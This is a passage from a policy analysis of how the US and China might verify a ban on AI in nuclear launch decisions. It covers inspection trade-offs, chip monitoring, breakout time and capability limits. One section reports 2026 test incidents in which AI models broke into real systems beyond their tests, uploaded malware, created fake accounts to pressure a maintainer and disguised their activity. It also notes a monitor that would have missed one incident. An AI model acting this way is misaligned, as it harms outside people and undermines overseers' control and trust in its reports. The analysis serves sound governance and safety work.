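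### What American and Chinese experts mean by human control

The two teams in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue define "meaningful human control" differently. The Brookings team lists three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must allow them to control it effectively.

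Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official Chinese military term. The Chinese experts take it to mean that people confirm what a weapon is doing at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before a strike, rather than relying only on the machine's judgment.

The American definition concerns how well a person decides, while the Chinese one mainly concerns when a person must confirm. An officer who approved a launch at every required point but did not understand the warning might meet the Chinese definition and fail the American one. Both definitions are unofficial, and neither team wrote theirs specifically for nuclear command.

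The Chinese glossary also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, following a 2022 Chinese government paper. These weapons can be highly autonomous as long as they always remain under human control and people can intervene at any time. Xi's statement that AI should remain under human control could mean something similar. If so, it would allow a machine to act without prior approval as long as someone could stop it, which is much weaker than requiring a person to start the action. The difference is especially important for nuclear missiles, because nobody can recall them after launch.

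The two sides also differ over "loss of control". Brookings defines it as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established Chinese definition of the term for AI and starts from its ordinary meaning, which includes a machine failing to work according to its rules or people's wishes, as well as people losing the ability to manage it. If a warning system produced a false alarm but its operators could still switch the system off, Chinese experts might call that a loss of control, while American experts would call it a malfunction.

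The Chinese and American definitions of human control could work well together. Negotiators would have to list the points at which a person must act, as in the Chinese approach, and specify what that person has to know, as in the American one. For example, an agreement could require an officer to examine data from two independent sensors before any attack warning reached the leader.

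## Can a rival check that AI has been kept out of a function?

To confirm that Chinese officers check two sensors before any attack warning reaches their leader, American inspectors would have to see how a Chinese warning center works. They would learn which sensors the center depends on and how long its officers take to decide, which the United States could use to plan an attack on it. China would worry about this even if its own inspectors could visit American centers in return, and the Pentagon would have the same worry about those visits.

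*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control in general. An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating without exposing weaknesses the inspecting state would want to exploit.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret, and its rival can respond with war or an arms race. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter secret arming. But if monitoring gives the rival too large a military advantage, the rival does better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Sometimes the rival needs more access than the inspected state can safely allow, so no deal is possible even though both states would prefer one.

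The monitoring a deal needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In simplified notation, a deal without inspections can work if

d × [q + t × (1 − q)] × S ≥ d × q × G − k

Here d is how much the states value the next period compared with this one, q is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, and t is the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict, G is how much better off a cheating state would be after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. With d = 0.9, q = 0.2, S = 1 and k = 0.1, the rival must detect at least 86 percent of unfinished efforts if G is 5, but only 61 percent if G is 4.

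The model assumes that the rival learns of a success immediately, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. This assumption fits a new missile better than a hidden change to launch software, which a state might prefer to keep quiet. The rival would then need to be better at detecting such a change than the formula implies.

The weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s are the closest historical parallel to inspecting a nuclear command system. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to fear for Saddam Hussein's safety. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran Saddam's personal security, and the presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the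 regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Negotiators have sometimes found a way around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe similar equipment that used neutron emissions to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They note that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet give answers that experts on both sides would have to accept.

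### Distinguishability, integration and the dead zone

Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through a state's armed forces and economy. The more integrated the technology, the more an inspection would reveal about other things.

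Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the Industrial Revolution. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Few obstacles to a deal. | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Inspections risk revealing too much, but states need fewer of them. |
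| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones. Cheating is hard to detect and inspections reveal too much. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

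Space technology entered the dead zone around 1970. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs, and American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons fairly well. Later spacecraft could approach another satellite to repair it or destroy it, and armed forces and companies came to depend on satellites for many purposes. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to check a ban could pose an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

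A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so the superpowers could limit them without inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that military AI will look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine how it works inside, and that governments will refuse such access because the same software will be in many other systems. This is plausible, but it goes beyond their data. AI isn't one of the 24 technologies, and they deliberately left out those that only improve other weapons, warning that the lack of agreements on these may just mean that states never saw much benefit in a limit. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and superpower relations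 were deteriorating for other reasons during some of the anti-satellite talks.

They suggest managing behavior instead of capabilities, so that governments watch for the effects of an action rather than for possession of a technology. This supports use limits in general. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage has occurred. That might be tolerable for a rule against AI attacks on hospital networks, but a response after a nuclear launch would be too late.

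### A model, a data center and a launch system

An agreement might require inspectors to examine a general AI model, the chip cluster that trained it, or AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Applying the scheme to these objects takes some judgment, because it was designed to assess whole technologies and to distinguish military from civilian use. For NC3, the relevant distinction is between software a rule allows and software it forbids.

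| Object | Can an observer recognize a forbidden use? | What else could an inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|
| General AI model | No. The weights are the same in every use. | Commercial secrets and many other military systems |
| Training cluster | Partly. The building is visible, but its work is not. | Research, commercial products and intelligence work |
| AI inside NC3 | Not without access to the software and its permissions. | Little about the civilian economy, but a great deal about how the state would fight a nuclear war |

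The general model clearly belongs in the dead zone, but a training cluster is harder to place. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that outsiders can find a cluster more easily because it is a large industrial installation, consumes a lot of power, and depends on a concentrated chip supply chain. But the same cluster can serve a chatbot company in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. Vaynman and Volpe rate high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

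Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could fit either category. The optimistic argument is that it is a niche function with one purpose, and that negotiators can describe the forbidden act in a sentence. Vaynman and Volpe found that states accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear plants because the plants revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear industry, but didn't mention wider military risks. Inspectors checking that AI has been excluded from NC3 might similarly need to see only the equipment that turns a decision into a launch order.

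This comparison is limited because those inspectors visited power stations and fuel plants, not command bunkers. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran likewise provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. A rival that understood a state's NC3 could learn where its leaders would go in a crisis, how orders reach its submarines and which link to break to stop those orders. The rival might then think it could prevent retaliation, and a launch exclusion is supposed to reduce the fear of that. NC3 is also less isolated than a power station, since the United States is connecting its NC3 to its other command networks.

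A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch is therefore easier to write than a rule on general-purpose AI, but routine inspections of working command systems look unrealistic. Checks would have to rely on evidence from outside those systems, or on a small component that a state could show its rival without exposing the network around it.

### Why monitoring chips mostly verifies capability limits

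The best-developed proposals for checking AI agreements involve monitoring computing power rather than command systems. Hatz reports an argument that checks on AI could become as manageable as nuclear ones if they focused on chips instead of software.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this could work. Companies and governments would declare their large clusters and what they used them for. A verifier would then check that the declarations were true, that the declared work followed the rules, that declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that nobody had a hidden cluster. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this.

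| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices intercept data passing between chips | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
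| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Already possible, with uncertain results |

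Other surveys reach similar conclusions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately, but that most technical methods need years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centers but probably could after five years of serious effort. It rates verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

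Even perfect monitoring of training would show which models a state had built, but not what it let them decide. A verifier could watch every large training run in China and still not know what AI in a Chinese missile warning center was allowed to do. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but software that judges missile warnings could run on far fewer. They acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

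There is a partial exception for a state's most advanced model. If only chips with approved security features could decrypt that model, the state might be able to prove that every copy was in a known place, and therefore that none was in its launch system. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult, but that strong security around a data center could help. The proof also wouldn't cover a smaller model or older automation such as Russia's Perimeter system.

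Cryptography could protect secrets during these checks. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a method in which a state's computer produces a short code that matches only the state's data and doesn't reveal the contents. Later, in a data center that both states oversee, the code confirms that the state has supplied the original data. An agreed program then tests the data and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried a simpler kind of private testing. Harack thinks today's commercial technology is probably good enough for commercial models but shouldn't be trusted with state secrets.

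For NC3, the larger difficulty is proving that the declaration is complete. A cryptographic test can show what a declared computer did, but a government would also have to show that no other computer had a role in launching missiles. Baker and colleagues note that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 10 percent chance of finding an undeclared system, a cheating government's chance of being caught would be closer to 10 percent.

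### Ways to check who makes the decision

Verifying a limit on how AI is used requires evidence about procedures and authority, which chip monitoring doesn't supply. No available method would prove that a rival has kept AI out of launch decisions, but some would provide useful evidence at an acceptable risk.

The United States and China could begin by exchanging the parts of their doctrine and regulations that set out who may assess a warning, issue an order and pass it on. Each would learn what the other's officers are supposed to do and could ask about gaps. Both could remove locations and timings, so they would give away little. The documents would not show whether officers follow the rules or whether their software leaves them any real choice, but they would make later evidence easier to interpret. For example, someone who knows the official procedure can learn more from a message intercepted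 during an exercise.

Demonstrations would add some physical evidence. A crew at a training site could run a launch drill with simulated data while foreign officers watched, to show that the launch does not proceed until two people act. Similarly, under the nuclear arms treaties of the 1990s, countries exhibited missiles so that inspectors would know what to look for. The visitors would learn that a procedure requiring people exists and works, but not whether operational centers use the same software or how quickly the host could change it.

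A more ambitious method would be to keep tamper-evident records of human authorization. Daley suggests similar records of how chips are used in training. In a launch system, an officer could sign each step with a physical key, and a sealed device would store the entry in a way that reveals any later change. The state would keep the records secret unless a dispute arose. The records could then show that a person had acted at every recorded step, and whether that person had taken long enough to review it.

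The records would leave out any equipment not connected to the recorder, and they couldn't show what an officer understood. They would also contain no real launch orders, only drills, tests and false alarms. The hardest part might be persuading armed forces to install the recorder. A flaw in the device could let an enemy block a valid order, and nuclear commanders are unlikely to trust hardware that a rival helped to approve.

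Inspections after an incident would expose less. Suppose a false alarm put one country's nuclear forces on alert. A joint team could examine the records of that event to establish which sensors raised the alarm, how the software handled it and who stopped it, without studying the rest of the network. Washington and Beijing might be able to request such an inquiry through the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026. Such inspections would miss any violation that caused no visible incident. A government might also refuse access while its forces were on alert, when its rival would most want an explanation.

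Both countries will spy on each other's nuclear command with or without an agreement. Satellites could observe missile defense tests but can't detect software permissions. But a state that replaced its launch crews with AI would train and house fewer officers, and its contractors and engineers would know why. Intelligence agencies might notice the drop in staffing or recruit someone who could explain it. They would find it much harder to detect software that took over part of a decision while the crews stayed at their posts.

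Gathering intelligence on nuclear command also carries risks that other monitoring doesn't. A government that discovered a foreign intrusion in its launch network couldn't easily tell whether the intruder was checking for AI or preparing to disable the missiles. And a state that found a violation might be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source.

Whistleblowers and interviews avoid the intrusion, but they would probably work less well here than at AI companies. Few people know how a launch system works, and they could face severe punishment for telling a foreign government.

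Combining exchanged procedures, demonstrations and existing intelligence looks like the most realistic way for a rival to check. This could expose a large, long-running program to automate launches, but probably not a small change to the software that filters warnings.

### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better verification technology could make an agreement less likely, because the tools that detect violations also help a rival infer other secrets. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare training runs above a certain size. Even summary data about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. A government must also consider what future AI could extract from data it hands over today.

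Fear of espionage can lead a government to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents of the deal can then cite that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of espionage.

Suppose a state can safely open eight sites and its rival needs to see six, so a deal is possible. New analytical tools then let the rival reach the same confidence from five sites, but they also reveal more about each one, so the state can safely open only four. A deal is no longer possible, even though monitoring has improved. If the tools had reduced the rival's needs to three sites, a deal would still be possible. The outcome depends on whether detection or unwanted inference improves faster, and Daley doesn't show that unwanted inference always improves faster.

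To slow the cycle, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning the inspected state could confirm that the monitoring equipment collected and passed on only the information needed to judge compliance. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not yet in a whole system facing a hostile state.

Governments must also decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments, since no instrument could determine how much risk was tolerable. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have needed the inspections. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly restrict AI's role in launch orders but not in warning software.

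Coe and Vaynman's model suggests a reply to Daley, which is that states need less monitoring when they have less reason to cheat. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to automate their launches, each did best if neither automated, and each would refrain if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to refrain. Suppose one state puts that likelihood at 60 percent, then runs a check that would catch a cheat only 30 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the state's estimate rises to about 68 percent, which is enough for it to refrain. If it had started at 40 percent, it would have needed a check that caught a cheat more than two-thirds of the time.

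The reply fails if a government sees an advantage in automating alone. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that automated launch systems can make nuclear threats more credible, because a leader who has given up some control is less able to back down. A state that automated for this reason would have to tell its rival, so the violation would not be hard to detect. Detection would be harder if a state automated secretly because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union, for example, kept its Perimeter system secret.

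The temptation to use AI also differs between parts of NC3. Most governments probably have little wish to let a machine order a launch, so modest checks might be enough to enforce a ban on that. But faster analysis of warnings is useful to a state whatever its rival does, so a ban on AI in warning systems would need much stricter monitoring. Inspectors would have to examine the sensors and software that armed forces are least willing to show them.

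## Can permitted AI development undo a limit on its use?

Even if inspectors could confirm that no Chinese or American AI system helped order a nuclear launch, both countries would go on improving their models. Either country could be ready to automate its launches soon after leaving the agreement. It could also use AI outside nuclear command to hunt for the other's missiles, or lose control of a model that then broke into the other's networks. Critics of use limits conclude that only a limit on capability would be enough.

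### How the Iran deal lengthened breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers let Iran continue enriching uranium, as it wanted, but kept it well short of a weapon. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually around 90 percent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so an inspector can't tell from a centrifuge what its owner will eventually make.

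Negotiators judged the danger by Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened this from two or three months to about a year. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would have taken more time.

The deal got to a year by combining several limits. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep only 300 kilograms of the product. For ten years, it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. Before the deal, it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was running roughly half of them.

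A rough calculation shows how the limits worked together. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and each old centrifuge supplied about 0.9 a year.

| Iran's position | Work left for one bomb | Centrifuges running | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal, with tons of reactor-grade uranium | 1,460 units | About 10,000 | About 2 months |
| Under the deal | 4,400 units | 5,060 | About 12 months |
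| Same centrifuges, with a stock of 60 percent uranium | 60 units | 5,060 | About 5 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, because a plant has to process tons of natural uranium to get a little reactor fuel. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has already had more than 70 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the limit on Iran's stockpile mattered a great deal. The 300 kilograms Iran was allowed would have supplied only about a quarter of the uranium for one bomb, and it would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. With the same 5,060 centrifuges and no limit on the stockpile, Iran could have made enough for a bomb in less than four months.

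### From the American exit to the wars

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Iran complied for another year and then exceeded the limits in steps. It passed the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in mid-2019, then enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. It also ended the extra inspections the deal provided for. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

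The nuclear deal let Iran test small numbers of advanced centrifuges, which helped it install them in quantity faster once it stopped complying. American engineers similarly developed missile interceptors under the ABM Treaty before the United States withdrew from it.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for the uranium. The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left outsiders knowing less about how close it was to a bomb.

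The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Trump said a key reason was to prevent an Iranian bomb, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reports that by June, negotiators were discussing enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. On June 17 Trump signed an interim agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The agreement left most of the nuclear dispute to two more months of talks.

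*Iran's uranium enrichment explained* (Liebergen, 2026) reported a week later that Iran still refused to give up enrichment. Former officials interviewed by Furlong in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* expected the success of inspections to depend on the scale, scope and degree of access. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported that in November the two sides were considering a 3.67 percent limit, the same as in 2015. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying an Al Arabiya report based on unnamed sources, so this is weak evidence that a deal was close. Even in that account, negotiators had not settled what inspectors could do.

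The 2015 limits on Iran's nuclear program worked as intended while Iran observed them, since a breakout would have taken about a year, long enough for other governments to notice and respond. But the limits could not keep those governments in the deal, which began to fail when the United States, one of the countries they protected, decided they were too weak and withdrew.

### What would set AI's breakout time?

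Changing the permissions of a model already connected to the launch network might take minutes, so most of AI's breakout time would be spent on the work before that. The armed forces would have to connect the model to old and varied equipment, test it for failures that must never happen, retrain crews and rewrite the rules on who may order what. Nuclear commanders tend to make such changes slowly. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a nuclear communications system until 2019.

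A state could do much of the slow work of automating its launches without breaking a rule that only requires a person to give the order. It could build a system that advises the launch crew, test it in exercises for years and train officers to rely on it. It might then need only days to automate its launches, while a state starting from nothing might need years. Like the enriched uranium in Iran's stockpile, the permitted adviser is most of the way to the forbidden product. An agreement could lengthen the last step by requiring advisory software to run on equipment with no physical link to the launch network.

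Model capability is growing much faster than armies change their procedures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

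The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that error equals a little over four months of progress, which makes little difference to an agreement meant to last for years.

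AI may also be speeding up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), and a rival government would probably see even less.

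This growth probably shortens some steps in a breakout more than others. Writing the software that links a model to a radar feed is close to the work METR tests, so that step should keep getting shorter. Retraining officers or persuading a general to trust the result is less like that work and may not speed up in the same way. The Iran deal limited the machines and material that determined breakout time. A limit on AI use places no comparable limit on what determines its breakout time, so an estimate made at the signing would soon be out of date.

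The best reply is that a short breakout time is dangerous only if breaking out would bring a large advantage. An Iranian bomb would have changed the balance of power in the Middle East. Automating a launch order would not help China destroy American missiles, or help the United States destroy Chinese ones. It would mainly make retaliation faster or more certain, and the other side could respond by protecting its own forces, without having to attack within weeks. The reply works less well for a rule that requires human approval of drone strikes, because an army with 100,000 drones might gain a decisive advantage in a battle by removing that approval overnight.

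### AI that threatens nuclear forces from outside

A launch exclusion would still let a state use AI against the other side's nuclear weapons, for example to search sonar recordings for submarines, pick out missile trucks in satellite images or find a way into command networks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, lists among the dangers of advanced AI capabilities that undermine deterrence and reward striking first.

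A small improvement in finding missiles can greatly increase an attacker's chance of destroying them all. Suppose a state hides 50 mobile launchers and an attacker must destroy every one. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and hitting each launcher, its chance of getting all 50 is about 1 in 200. At 99 percent, it is about 3 in 5. This calculation is based on the assumption that success against one launcher doesn't affect the odds against another. An attack on the network that carries launch orders could disable many launchers at once, which is one reason governments fear such an attack so much.

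Reaching 99 percent is hard partly for physical reasons. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and related targets, but a later US Air Force survey found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Half an hour after it was last seen, a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometers. If software cut the delay between sighting and strike to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 35 square kilometers. But a missile fired from another continent needs around 30 minutes to arrive, so the attacker would also have to track the truck during the flight.

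Submarines are even harder to detect, because radar and light barely penetrate seawater and the ocean is full of other noise. Better software can get more information from a faint signal, but only if sensors are close enough to record it.

Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was spending more on secret research into using AI to find and track mobile nuclear missiles. That year, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, based on workshops with specialists. Some participants doubted that AI could find and track such missiles, while others thought it could make retaliatory forces vulnerable. Several pointed out that a state might panic if it merely believed its forces were vulnerable.

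Experts disagree about whether submarines and mobile missiles can stay hidden. Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that new sensors and data processing would probably make submarines detectable by the 2050s. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more skeptical in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), arguing that an attacker would need near-certain success against several kinds of weapon at once and that defenders would adapt. Geist argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that is hiding, for instance with better decoys. No public evidence shows that any state can now locate all of a major rival's submarines and mobile missiles at the same time.

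The threat to networks has developed faster. In 2026 AI models broke into several real organizations' systems during tests, without a person directing each step. Unlike those systems, launch networks generally can't be reached over the internet. But armed forces buy software and parts from companies that are online, so isolation from the internet doesn't fully protect launch networks.

These dangers would make a launch exclusion less equal than it looks. China has fewer missile submarines than the United States, and American analysts have long considered them noisier. If American AI made Chinese forces easier to find, Beijing would have more reason to let machines launch its weapons before an attack destroyed them, and the exclusion would forbid that response. China could instead build more launchers, as it has been doing, or disperse them more widely.

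AI-assisted searches threaten missiles with or without a launch exclusion. Without one, a government that feared losing its missiles might automate their launch, and a false alarm could then start a war. The exclusion is therefore most useful when leaders feel least secure, but that is also when they would find it hardest to keep.

### When models leave their assigned tasks

A use limit depends on AI doing only what its owner assigns it. Several security tests in 2026 gave reasons to doubt this. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

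In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

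Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July 2026 while testing Mythos 5. It had deliberately left internet access on, with the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people or organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026).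 The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, according to Scientific American.

AISI's researchers then recreated the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies.

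None of these incidents would have broken a rule about deployment, because they all happened in tests. A state could comply with a launch exclusion while a hacking model being tested in one of its laboratories broke into a rival's military network. The rival would then have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the intrusion was an accident or the start of an attack. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September would help, provided someone noticed the escape in time to use it.

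The incidents also affect how a state would have to exclude a model from launch controls. If models sometimes act against their own statements about harm, telling a model to stay away from the controls is not enough. The state would have to leave it no physical path to them, so that the exclusion doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The incidents are less alarming in some respects. The testers had asked the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that ordinary users face. Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents kept to their assigned exercise, worked alone and did not hide what they had done. But Scientific American reports that the model in the AISI case edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it.

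Both organizations also concluded that better isolation would help. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended, and AISI argues that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. An agreement could require states to isolate hacking models during tests but still let them make the models more capable. Isolation is a better safeguard than monitoring alone. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the target was simulated.

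### The case for limiting capability itself

Some researchers think all such measures do too little. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop AI from advancing toward systems much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition through a joint council and try to bring in every other country.

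The draft sets its main limits by the number of calculations used in training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

These limits are strict enough to rule out training some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the highest permitted amount of computing to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. The coalition would also find existing AI chips and keep any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored buildings. It would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the monitoring. It could impose sanctions on a state that refused to stop, and eventually act to disrupt the work. The halt might last for decades.

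The argument for stopping at training is that later controls are harder, because once a state has a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to watch every computer able to run it. The main danger the draft describes is that a superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction. A system that could do this would not need to be put in charge of missiles, so a launch exclusion would be almost irrelevant. The draft argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or thinks that developers will learn to control such systems as they build them, has much less reason to accept one.

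A capability limit would have a breakout time too. Because the draft lets states keep their chips for existing AI, a government that left the agreement could resume large training runs quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the delay to a decade or more, but the draft rejects this as too costly and relies on monitoring and enforcement. The draft's limits would be easier to verify than a use limit, but the draft would still need a separate rule on launches to cover existing models.

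It would require the United States to give up its lead and both countries to give inspectors continuing physical access to their chips, which would put other secrets at some risk. Their companies and financial markets would bear heavy losses. The draft acknowledges that the political will for this doesn't exist.

### Are use limits the most that rivals will accept?

Supporters of use limits argue that the Trump administration wants to protect the American lead in AI, and that China has no obvious reason to accept a cap while it is trying to catch up. A launch exclusion would require both governments to give up only something that neither seems to want, so they might accept it now.

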